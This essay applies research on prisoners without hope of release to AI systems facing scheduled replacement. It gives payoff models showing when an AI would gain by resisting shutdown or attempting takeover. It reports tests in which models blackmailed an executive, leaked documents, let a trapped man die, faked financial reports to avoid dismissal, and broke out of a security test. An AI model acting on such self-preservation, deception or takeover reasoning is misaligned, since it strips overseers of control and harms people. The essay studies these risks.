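The largest comparison comes from Florida. Cunningham and Sorensen (2006), in an earlier article also called *Nothing to Lose?*, compared 1,897 prisoners serving life without parole with 7,147 serving ten years or more. All had entered the state's prisons between 1998 and 2002 and were still there at the end of 2003. Cunningham and Sorensen used official records to measure how long each prisoner went before committing a potentially violent act. Life prisoners had similar rates of violent misconduct to other long-term prisoners held at the same level of security.

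The other prisoners could not gain much by behaving well, since Florida required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences. Somebody with 20 years could earn at most three years off. But if that person assaulted someone, a court could add years to their time in prison. If this threat were preventing much violence, the life prisoners should have been noticeably more violent.

Sorensen and Reidy compared life prisoners who could never get parole with those who could. They found no significant difference in the number of rule violations or in the time before the first one. A slightly larger share of the prisoners without parole broke the rules at the start, but that share fell over the first 18 months and then matched the other group's. If the missing incentive were the cause, the gap should have widened, because parole gets closer every year for those who can get it. An early gap that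 closes looks more like the shock of the sentence wearing off.

In Texas, people convicted of capital murder but not sentenced to death had to wait either 15 years or 35 to 40 years before they could apply for parole. Morris, Longmire and colleagues (2010), in *Institutional Misconduct and Differential Parole Eligibility Among Capital Inmates*, examined the full disciplinary histories of those whose crimes dated from 1987 to 1994. The prisoners with the longer wait were less likely to commit serious or violent misconduct. The waiting period presumably depended on the date of the crime, so the two groups may have spent their early years in prison under different conditions. But the result is the opposite of what marginal deterrence predicts, so those conditions would have had to more than offset any increase in misconduct caused by the longer wait.

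### Condemned prisoners in an ordinary prison

Prisoners sentenced to death in a state that carries out executions cannot receive a heavier sentence for a new assault or murder. Most American prisons keep them in some form of isolation, where they have few chances to attack anyone, so their records are weak evidence of what they would do with more freedom.

Missouri is an exception. Since 1991 it has housed condemned prisoners in the general population of the Potosi Correctional Center, a maximum-security prison. Yale Law School's *Rethinking Death Row* (2016) reports that there were 28 of them in 2015, and that they shared cells with other prisoners and had the same privileges. They had good reason to take their sentences seriously, because Missouri has executed over half of its death row prisoners, compared with 18% nationally, according to The Marshall Project's *Since Death Penalty’s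 Return 50 Years Ago, Missouri Executes Prisoners at High Rate* (2026).

Cunningham, Reidy and Sorensen (2005), in *Is death row obsolete?*, reviewed about a decade in which Missouri housed condemned prisoners with other inmates. None of the condemned prisoners killed or tried to kill anyone. They were violent at about the same rate as prisoners serving life without parole, and at a much lower rate than prisoners who could get parole.

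The absence of killings is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 70 condemned prisoners lived at Potosi for ten years and killed at an average rate of one murder per 700 prisoner-years, there would still be a 37% chance of no murders in the whole decade. At the same rate, a prison with 7,000 such prisoners would average ten murders a year. Less serious violence is more common, so the comparison of overall rates deserves more weight.

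The favourable comparison with parole-eligible prisoners has a different weakness. Missouri may send people with shorter sentences to a maximum-security prison because they have been violent elsewhere, whereas it sends condemned prisoners there because of their sentence. An earlier study, *No Hope for Parole* (Sorensen and Wrinkle, 1996), avoids some of this problem by covering the whole state. It compared the 93 men under sentence of death and the 323 serving life without parole in Missouri as of January 1993, all for first-degree murder, with 232 men serving life with the possibility of parole. The three groups had similar disciplinary records, and the small differences disappeared after the study controlled for other characteristics.

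Even these men still had some hope, since courts overturn death sentences and governors commute them. Brian Dorsey, a condemned prisoner at Potosi, cut hair for inmates, officers and wardens, lived in the prison's honor dorm and broke no rule in more than 17 years. Over 70 correctional officers supported his request for clemency, but Missouri executed him in 2024.

### Why they might behave

Dorsey still had things to lose, including his job, better housing and the trust of the staff. Before life without parole became common, prison staff generally regarded life prisoners as among the easiest to manage. Sorensen and Reidy list possible reasons: life prisoners accept their fate, grow older, adapt to prison, get used to the small privileges that good behavior earns, and hope for release. Life without parole removes only the hope of release.

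The evidence that privileges deter misconduct by life prisoners is indirect, because none of these studies compares life prisoners who have many privileges with those who have few. The Yale report by Aldape, Cooper and colleagues cites research that links isolation with more violence in prison. This fits the idea that people with nothing left to lose become more dangerous. But prisons isolate people they already consider violent, and long isolation also damages mental health, so the link would probably exist even if no prisoner cared about privileges.

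Residual stakes could also explain the puzzling result from Texas. A good cell or a tolerable job is worth more to someone who will live with it for 40 years than to someone who may leave after 15. A longer sentence would therefore leave a prisoner with less hope of release but more reason to make prison bearable. Morris and colleagues' finding is consistent with this explanation but is not a test of it.

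Older prisoners behave better, but age only partly explains how life prisoners behave. In Georgia, prisoners who were ten years older on arrival committed about half an infraction fewer each year, against an average of just under one. The Sentencing Project's *A Matter of Life* reports that 56% of life prisoners in Michigan are 55 or older, and that three-quarters of those are serving life without parole. Because so many are old, a snapshot of life prisoners will show little misconduct. But the Florida study followed people for six years at most, so decades of ageing cannot account for its result, and researchers can control for age on arrival. In *Study Explores Aging Inmates and Prison Misconduct*, Karnbach (2025) also describes University of Mississippi research on the many prisoners who still cause trouble after decades inside.

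Differences in who gets the sentence are harder to allow for. Some of Florida's life prisoners are murderers, while others were sentenced under repeat-offender laws. The Marshall Project's *Two Strikes and You're in Prison Forever* (2021) describes Mark Jones, who got life without parole for a failed carjacking after an earlier year in prison for stealing tools. Somebody who killed once in a family quarrel may also be easier to manage than a robber with ten convictions. If life prisoners would have been unusually peaceful under any other sentence, having nothing to lose could be making them more violent even when their rate of violence is similar to other prisoners'. The Texas comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because everyone in it had committed capital murder.

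Comparing prisoners only within the same custody level can also conceal an effect. *Evaluation of a prison violence prevention program* explains that North Carolina prisons set custody levels partly by past behavior and perceived threat. Cunningham and Sorensen argue that prison departments should reconsider how heavily they weigh sentence length, which implies that a life sentence can put a peaceful person under high security. A prisoner serving twenty years might be placed there only for being violent. The table illustrates the result with invented figures.

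| | 1,000 life prisoners | 1,000 twenty-year prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Under high security | 1,000, of whom 12% are violent | 300, of whom 12% are violent |
| Under medium security | none | 700, of whom 4% are violent |
| Violent overall | 12% | 6.4% |

At the same custody level the two groups appear equally violent, yet the life prisoners are almost twice as violent overall. Sorensen and Reidy's comparison has less of this problem, because both groups had life sentences and prisons generally hold such people under similar conditions. The studies make a large rise in violence unlikely, but we cannot tell from them whether a prisoner behaves well to keep a job or would have behaved well anyway.

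### When good conduct stops bringing release

Separating those two requires a change in incentives unrelated to what the prisoners are like. Georgia made such a change in 1998, when its corrections department announced that anyone convicted of certain crimes after the end of 1997 would have to serve at least 90% of their sentence. Most of the people affected had committed assault or robbery. For other crimes, the parole board kept its usual power to release prisoners early.

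Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, compared how conduct changed in the two groups among people sentenced between 1993 and 2001. The reform raised average time served by only about two months relative to the other group, because most people convicted of the affected crimes had already been serving nearly 90% of their sentences. It mainly removed the chance of getting out 20 to 30% early, as about a fifth of them had before. Any change in behavior is therefore more likely to come from the lost incentive than from the extra time inside.

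| Outcome | Average | Change linked to the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Infractions per year, everyone | 0.94 | +0.05 (could easily be chance) |
| Infractions per year, without the most disruptive 2% | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| Share with any infraction | 57% | +2.4 points |
| Rehabilitation programs completed per year | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Share back in prison within three years of release | 22% | +6.5 points |

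The rise in infractions is clear only when the most disruptive prisoners are excluded, which is a reason for suspicion. But Kuziemko sensibly expects this difference, because a parole board would never have released the worst-behaved prisoners early, so they lost nothing from the reform. The share of prisoners with any infraction, which includes everyone and can't be dominated by a few people, also rose. The figures for rehabilitation programs are less reliable because prisons were getting better at recording them during the same years.

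Arizona went further by ending discretionary release. Macdonald (2024), in *Truth in Sentencing, Incentives and Recidivism*, estimates that rule infractions among the affected prisoners rose by 22 to 55% and their enrolment in education fell by 24%. They were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to reoffend after release. Courts had also given these prisoners sentences about 20% shorter, so the loss of the incentive was not the only change. A larger rise in infractions than Georgia's 13% would make sense if more prisoners in Arizona had a real chance of early release to lose.

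Parole boards can make this incentive very strong. *Mental Health Risk Factors and Parole Decisions* reports that any serious misconduct in the year before a hearing reduced a prisoner's likelihood of parole by 92%.

### Near and distant release

These results seem to conflict with those on life prisoners. If losing the chance of early release made prisoners in Georgia and Arizona behave worse, life prisoners with no chance of release should behave worse too.

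Part of the reason is that most life prisoners who can get parole must wait many years for it, so early in their sentences they have little more reason to behave than prisoners who can never get it. If a prisoner values freedom 20% less for each year of waiting, release in three years keeps about half its value, while release in 25 years keeps 0.4%. Taking away parole that is decades away therefore has almost no effect on a prisoner's incentive to behave today. In Georgia, by contrast, somebody with a five-year sentence could lose 12 to 18 months of freedom that was only a few years away.

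A 13% rise in misconduct is also small enough to be compatible with studies that report "similar" rates, especially the smaller studies. If 20% of Missouri's parole-eligible life prisoners had committed an assault, a rate 13% higher would mean about eight more offenders among the 323 men serving life without parole, a difference that chance alone often produces.

The remaining incentives also differ between prisons. When Georgia announced its reform, the president of the prison officers' union asked "what carrot or stick is there for inmates?" and pointed out that the state's prisons no longer had weights or television. Kuziemko notes that officers still had other means of control, such as recommending solitary confinement or refusing to protect a prisoner from an abusive inmate. But if a prison has taken away most of its privileges, early release is a larger share of what prisoners can earn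 by behaving well. At Potosi, condemned prisoners had no release date but kept the same privileges as other prisoners.

Some people sentenced to die in prison later get a chance of release. *Hopeful* (Laibe, 2023), an undergraduate thesis, draws on interviews and survey answers from 12 people in Washington State who had not expected to leave prison until changes in the law allowed them to seek early release. Many described becoming more engaged and better behaved after gaining that hope. All 12 had secured release, so the thesis leaves out anyone who got the same chance and did not change, or who changed and stayed in prison. Some of the 12 believed that officers had written them up for infractions to disqualify them. The chance of release gives prisoners who expect this much less reason to behave well, because good conduct no longer protects them from losing that chance.

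## Whether scheduled replacement removes an AI system's reason to behave

An AI system that its operators plan to switch off may have nothing comparable to what prisoners serving life without parole can still lose, such as a cell, a job and visitors. Companies routinely retire AI models when a better or cheaper one is ready, even if the old one has behaved well. The second-term Brazilian mayors were in a similar position, because they had to leave office however honestly they governed. If the threat of replacement was making the system behave, a fixed date might remove that restraint.

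### What misconduct costs

A threat of replacement deters a system only if misbehaving makes replacement more likely and the system has a stake in continuing. The deterrent is therefore

(chance of replacement if it misbehaves − chance if it behaves) × value of continuing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that continuing to run is worth 100 to a system, and that a well-behaved system has a 10% chance of replacement. The operators catch misconduct half the time and always replace a system they catch. If they miss it, the chance of replacement stays at 10%. Misconduct therefore raises the chance of replacement from 10% to 55% (50% plus half of 10%), which is an expected loss of 45 for the system.

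| Chance of replacement if the system behaves | Chance if it misbehaves | What misconduct costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 45 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The last row shows unconditional replacement, where the system would have nothing to lose even if the stake were a million instead of 100. But most of the deterrent is gone well before replacement is certain. A system that expects replacement with 90% probability has only 5 left to lose.

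Replacing a system for any misconduct its operators caught, petty or grave, would weaken deterrence less than replacing it on a fixed date, because the system would still have 45 to lose by its first offence.

A system that could avert its replacement also has a motive to misbehave. If avoiding replacement is worth 100 to the system, misconduct that cuts a certain replacement to a 60% chance gains it 40. Even an attempt with a 1% chance of success is worth making, because it has an expected value of 1 and failure leaves the system no worse off. By contrast, if a system faces only a 10% chance of replacement and a failed attempt at resistance always leads to replacement, resisting is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

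A system scheduled for replacement some time from now still has something to lose by misbehaving, but it has less to lose as the date approaches. Suppose that each day of running is worth 1 to the system, that replacement is due in 100 days, and that the operators immediately replace a system they catch misbehaving. With a 50% chance of being caught, the system's expected loss from misconduct is 50 on the first day, 5 when ten days remain and 0.5 on the last day.

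The temptation to avert the replacement does not shrink in the same way. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of winning another 100 days, and failure means immediate replacement. On the first day, with 100 days left, the expected loss is 60 days and the expected gain is 40. Once fewer than 67 days remain, the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

### What the argument assumes

The system must have aims that extend beyond its present task. If it aims only to finish a report, being replaced next week doesn't interfere with that aim, although being replaced halfway through the report would. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke out of a security test and 700 of them compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how their automated scorer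 worked. A system can evidently do serious harm while pursuing a task, even if it has no stake in what happens to it next month.

The system must also believe the notice. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the notice is false or that the operators will drop the plan, leaving the usual 10% chance of replacement if it behaves. It then expects replacement with 82% probability if it behaves and 91% if it misbehaves, so misconduct raises the probability by 9 percentage points. Doubt about the notice therefore preserves a little of the deterrent. It could also encourage the system to resist, if the system concludes that the operators can still change their minds.

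A system can value continuing to run without being afraid or conscious. It could value running only as a means to something else, since it cannot pursue a goal while it is switched off. But this value changes its choices only if it is large enough compared with everything else that affects them. If a system has an aversion to deceiving people equivalent to a loss of 50, it will not deceive anyone for a gain of 40 from averting its replacement. The aversion remains after the operators announce a replacement date.

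Finally, the system needs something to gain, which might be avoiding replacement or finishing a task by a forbidden shortcut.

### Striking first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals partly conflict with people's, that can anticipate what people will do, and that are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping control. They believe that many future systems will fit this description. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. If 40% of its goals overlap with the owner's, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this, and it can foresee that the police and the courts will side with the owner.

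Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between AI and humanity, in which attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

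The AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. It gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with fines or criminal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything if humans get their way.

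Salib and Goldstein describe this as a lack of marginal deterrence and cite Stigler. But Stigler's assailant could have avoided execution by not assaulting anyone, whereas the AI in their model cannot avoid shutdown by behaving well.

The AI's reason to attack is the payoff of 1,000 in the top left cell, which it can get only if fighting back gives it some chance of surviving or winning. If shutdown were unconditional, the AI would get nothing whether or not it fought, so it would have no reason to fight. The model therefore describes replacement that the AI might be able to prevent.

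Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the result also depends on the payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because war destroys much of what the winner hoped to seize, each side would do best to stay peaceful as long as it expected the other to do so. Salib and Goldstein defend the version with the 5,000 payoff partly because it is the hardest to solve.

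A legal right not to be shut down gives a well-behaved AI system something to lose, but it works only if humans also gain enough to respect it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, such rights raise what the AI gets by obeying from 0 to 1,500, which beats the 1,000 it gets by fighting. Humans still exploit its labour and get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack by humans yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, they are left with at most 2,999 after giving up the 1,000 or more needed to make obedience worthwhile. They could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. Humans also can't credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems grow more capable. Salib and Goldstein instead favour rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides profit from continued trade.

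Salib and Goldstein don't think current systems are strong enough for this kind of conflict, because people can switch them off. The July incident makes that less reassuring. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but according to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A system's weakness also does more to make its attacks fail than to stop it from attempting them. Salib and Goldstein write that weak systems gain nothing by attacking because they would probably fail, but a system that is certain to be shut down may have no reason not to try.

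### How patience and risk affect the choice

A second model expresses the same concern in terms of time. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines a system that earns one unit of reward at each step it runs. At every step there is a chance p that humans shut it down for good. The system can instead seize control at a one-time cost, after which nobody can stop it. It values each later step at a fraction γ of the one before, so a γ close to 1 means that it is very patient. Seizing control pays if it costs less than

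γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of running forever after giving up the present step to the takeover. The second is the value of continuing under human control. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the terms are 99 and 50.25, so the system would accept a loss of up to 48.75 units to take over. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the difference is negative, and the system would not take over even without any such loss. Even if shutdown were certain, this impatient system would be indifferent between taking over and continuing under human control.

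Saklakov assumes that takeovers always succeed. The last column of this table instead shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, if trying carries no penalty in itself but failure means immediate shutdown. Both columns use a γ of 0.99.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Highest cost worth paying for a sure takeover | Chance of success needed for a free attempt |
|---|---|---|
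| 0% | none | never worthwhile |
| 1% | 48.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 89.8 | 9% |
| 100% | 98 | 1% |

If takeover is sure to work, going from a 1% risk of shutdown per step to certain shutdown only doubles what a patient system would give up to take over, because the 1% risk already removes about half of its expected future. If takeover can fail, certain shutdown makes a much bigger difference. A system facing it will attempt takeover with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, while a system facing the 1% risk needs better than even odds. Announcing a firm shutdown date could therefore be most dangerous with systems that are unlikely to succeed.

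In the model, the chance of shutdown is the same at every step however the system behaves, unless it takes over. Because good conduct never benefits the system under this assumption, the model can't show that the benefit disappears when replacement becomes certain. If good conduct instead lowered the risk of shutdown from 10% to 1% per step, staying under human control would be worth 50 units to the patient system instead of about 9, and the system could lose that difference by misbehaving.

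Saklakov also argues that if people know a system would lose nothing by seizing control, they will shut it down first, and that a system that expects this has even less reason to wait. Peace is stable only if the system would be worse off after a takeover. Saklakov represents a system that shares human values as one that would be enormously worse off after a takeover, and such a system never attempts one, however high the risk of shutdown.

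In a reply titled *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, the AI researcher Alexey Potapov (2026) challenges the idea that an advanced system must choose between submission and takeover. Potapov suggests that it could cooperate with people while helping to build machine-run industry in space, and so gradually become harder to shut down. Early conflict would cut it off from the factories it still needed, so it would have more to lose by fighting. Potapov concedes that people may be unable to commit credibly to continued cooperation.

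This route would take decades or longer, so it offers nothing to a system due to be replaced next month, unless its successor would continue the project.

### When the successor has the same goals

If a system values running only as a means to its goals, it should care what its successor will do. If it would achieve 100 units of its goals by continuing, the value of continuing is 100 minus whatever the successor would achieve of those same goals.

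| Successor | What it achieves of the old system's goals | Value of continuing | Gain from cutting certain replacement to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goals | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Partly shared goals | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Same goals, equally capable | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Same goals, more capable | 120 | −20 | −8 |

In the last row, the system does better by its own standards if it lets its successor replace it. A committed doctor might likewise be glad to hand a clinic to a better doctor.

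Salib and Goldstein don't develop this position, but parts of their article support it. They argue that a system will resist both shutdown and changes to its goals, since either would stop it from achieving its current goals. They also observe that if many copies of a system have identical goals and can coordinate, we can best describe them as a single decision-maker. The same could be true of successive versions. They mention tests in which models that expected to be replaced by a system with different goals tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to other servers. Those tests don't show how the models would have treated a successor that shared their goals.

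On this view, replacement by a successor with the same goals gives an AI system no reason to behave or misbehave. Even replacing only the systems that misbehaved would not deter misconduct, because a system would lose nothing by being replaced, however likely replacement was.

The operators may have another deterrent, though, because they will probably train the successor differently if they discover misconduct. Suppose that the successor has a 90% chance of keeping the system's goals if the system behaves. If it misbehaves, the operators catch it half the time and then always give the successor different goals, so the chance falls to 45%. If the system values keeping its goals at 100, misconduct again lowers its expected value by 45, even though its replacement is certain. A fixed replacement date therefore doesn't remove every reason to behave if the system's conduct still affects what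 comes after it. But this deterrent also gives the system a reason to hide goals its operators dislike, or to secretly influence the successor's training.

Salib and Goldstein point out that nobody can reliably check an AI system's goals, so an outgoing system might have little reason to trust its developer's assurance that its successor has the same goals. A developer also shouldn't preserve harmful goals just to make the handover peaceful.

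### Whether AI systems have such a stake

The legal scholar Noam Kolt questions whether the threat of replacement matters to an AI system at all. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the self-interest on which employers and courts rely is "arguably absent" in AI agents. Bonuses and penalties work on people because people care about money and freedom, whereas an AI agent pursues whatever its training has led it to pursue. Much of the harm AI agents do also comes from incompetence, which threats would not fix, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy because the question is unfamiliar.

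Developers could try to give AI agents self-interest so that incentives would work on them. Kolt warns that this might backfire, because an agent that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else. Making a system value its own survival in order to threaten it with replacement would create the problem that the threat was meant to solve.

Kolt's argument is strongest against treating AI systems as if they were human employees, and weaker against Salib and Goldstein's argument, in which AI systems value survival only because it serves some other goal. Kolt also accepts that AI agents can deceive and manipulate people, so a lack of self-interest would not make them loyal.

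The philosopher David Thorstad addresses that weaker point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He accepts that survival would help with a wide range of goals, but denies that systems with those goals will therefore try to survive. A system may have many goals, including respecting what people want, and that goal can outweigh whatever the system would achieve by staying on. To predict resistance, we need to know what the goals are and how much each one counts. Predicting resistance that would cause a catastrophe requires still more, because a catastrophe would defeat many goals.

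Some formal arguments seem to supply the missing step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running but still stop when asked, either because it cares about obeying or because the request suggests that continuing would do harm.

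The second reason, that an urgent order to stop is evidence of danger, has little force for scheduled replacement, because a notice that a cheaper model will arrive in March is not a sign of danger. Only a system that cares about people's wishes for their own sake would have a reason to accept the replacement quietly.

Other arguments rest on counting the goals a system might have. Saklakov relies on one such result, which implies that almost any randomly chosen goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad examines a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They start with a goal that favours shutdown in some new situation, then swap the value of being off with that of a state the system can keep returning to. If the system is patient enough, the new goal favours staying on, and it fits the training equally well because the training covered neither state. There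 can be many such states, each allowing a different swap, so goals that favour shutdown are a small minority.

This argument works only if training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. Thorstad replies that AI systems generalize from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. If training teaches a system to respect people's decisions, that should also affect how it responds to an unfamiliar shutdown notice.

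Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that they would do so even if it caused a catastrophe. Many kinds of misconduct are much less serious than that. A system might leak a document or blackmail a manager, as some models have done in tests, because it gives too little weight to human wishes, yet still give them enough weight that it wouldn't kill anyone.

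### Where the positions part

Salib and Goldstein's conclusion applies only to systems whose goals conflict with those of people. Thorstad argues that nobody has established that future systems will care so little about human wishes, but does not show that systems with conflicting goals would be safe. Both could be right. They disagree mainly about what training produces, which cannot be settled with a payoff table.

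The disagreement over successors is partly about why companies replace AI systems. Salib and Goldstein expect an owner to replace a system because its goals are unwanted, so the successor's goals will differ by design. If a company wants a faster model and trains it to behave similarly, the old system loses far less by its own standards. Thorstad mentions a test by Google DeepMind researchers in which models stopped resisting shutdown after learning that a more capable system would replace them, which fits the view that the successor matters. But the resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained how to comply with the shutdown request, so the models may have misunderstood the request before.

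The positions also differ on how much a fixed replacement date weakens a system's reason to behave. If Kolt is right, the date has no effect, because the threat of replacement was never what made the system behave. For Salib and Goldstein, a system whose goals conflict with its owner's already expects to be shut down, so an official date mostly confirms that expectation. The date matters most to a system that wants to continue and had reason to believe that good conduct would help it do so.

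## What AI models did when told they would be replaced

Researchers have run many experiments in which an AI model learns that someone plans to shut it down or replace it. In the best-known ones, the model could prevent this, so they mainly test whether models try to escape. They provide much less evidence about whether a fixed replacement date removes a model's reason to behave.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

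In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts that a model chooses without anyone asking for them. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company. Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it with another system that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair.

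Anthropic varied whether Alex faced replacement or read emails ruling it out. It also varied whether Alex had instructions to serve American interests at a company that was turning towards a global strategy, or had no set goal and no conflict with the company. When Alex faced both the threat and the conflict, the new system had the opposite goals to Alex's. When Alex faced only the threat, the new system had the same priorities but performed better.

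A separate scenario tested espionage by having a supposed competitor that shared Alex's goal ask for confidential blueprints. In the version with a goal conflict but no threat, Alex had a guarantee that it would not be shut down or restricted, and leaking would not increase its influence at the company. The table shows results for six of the models, with 100 runs of each version.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat alone | Leak, goal conflict alone |
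|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle over the threat of replacement alone, but it leaked documents almost every time its goal conflicted with the company's. For that model, replacement seems to have mattered only because it endangered the goal in its instructions. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed him even when the new system shared its priorities. This looks like evidence against the idea that a system has little to lose if its successor has the same goals. But some models did not believe the description of the successor, and one objected that it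 "cannot be verified." Others asserted that self-preservation was critical but gave little reason.

In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) argues that the incentives created by the threat are the best explanation of what the models did. The models didn't blackmail anyone or leak information when there was no threat or conflict, which supports this. But incentives can't be the whole explanation. When both the threat and the conflict were present, Anthropic also tested telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%, although Anthropic attached no penalty to either act.

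### A motive to escape

In Anthropic's experiment, blackmail could stop the replacement. In one message, Claude Opus 4 offered to keep the affair secret if Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had also ruled out the alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the model could not reach the chief executive or the board, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. The experiment therefore measured how often a model used blackmail when it was the only way to avoid replacement. In a test of marginal deterrence, the replacement would have to go ahead whatever the model did, and misconduct would have to bring some other benefit.

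The study comes closest to such a test in the espionage scenario, where Claude Opus 4 leaked in 57% of runs with no threat of replacement and 96% with one. The threat may have left it with nothing to lose. But the leak may also have been an attempt to somehow prevent the replacement, or to serve American interests one last time before a system with opposite goals took over.

The guarantee in the version without a threat further complicates the comparison. If the model believed it would keep running whatever it did, it had nothing to lose by leaking in that version either. Marginal deterrence would then predict the same rate of leaking in both versions, and the 39-point difference would need another explanation. If the model instead assumed that it would be replaced for leaking, lost deterrence could explain part of the difference. Anthropic's emails ruled out replacement whatever direction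 the company took, but they left open what would happen to a model that leaked.

In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. When the models faced both a threat of replacement and a goal conflict, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22%. Claude Sonnet 4 let Kyle die much less often than it blackmailed him, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no such drop. Anthropic describes no difference in penalty between the two acts, so penalties probably don't explain Claude Sonnet 4's drop. The model may have had a stronger aversion to killing.

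Even a threat that depends on performance can encourage misconduct if the model controls the evidence. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a company's financial reports after warning them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. In the third year of losses, three of the models each faked a profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two of five. They often also overwrote the original data. These rates are very rough, with only five runs per model, but the incentive is clear, because a false report could save the model's position.

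Lu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 dilemmas and asked models for both a public answer and a hidden "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat chose to preserve itself by harmful means in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its inner thoughts. The 92.7% figure is weak evidence of what the model would do, because asking for a hidden thought encourages it to write as a character with something to hide.

Anthropic's scenarios have a similar weakness. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and placed the affair and the replacement close together, which made blackmail an obvious next step in the story. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This suggests that tests can understate misconduct, although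 what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior. Perez points out that such experiments show that the behavior is possible but don't show that it is common.

### Newer models

The models in the 2025 study are now several generations old. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

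Some of these models probably recognised the test. In its safety report (system card) for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it withheld the full results for an expanded set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model often said that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the 96% for Claude Opus 4, so recognition of the test probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

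Anthropic's training experiments suggest that the model's dispositions account for the rest. The training aimed to change those dispositions, while the threat of replacement in the test stayed the same. Training a model on examples in which it passed up similar opportunities for misconduct lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning behind those choices lowered it to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In another experiment, documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

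Anthropic's overall assessments of its later models have varied more. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to a commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the remaining problems in Mythos 5.1 arise when the model pursues a task, for example when it works around safety filters. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

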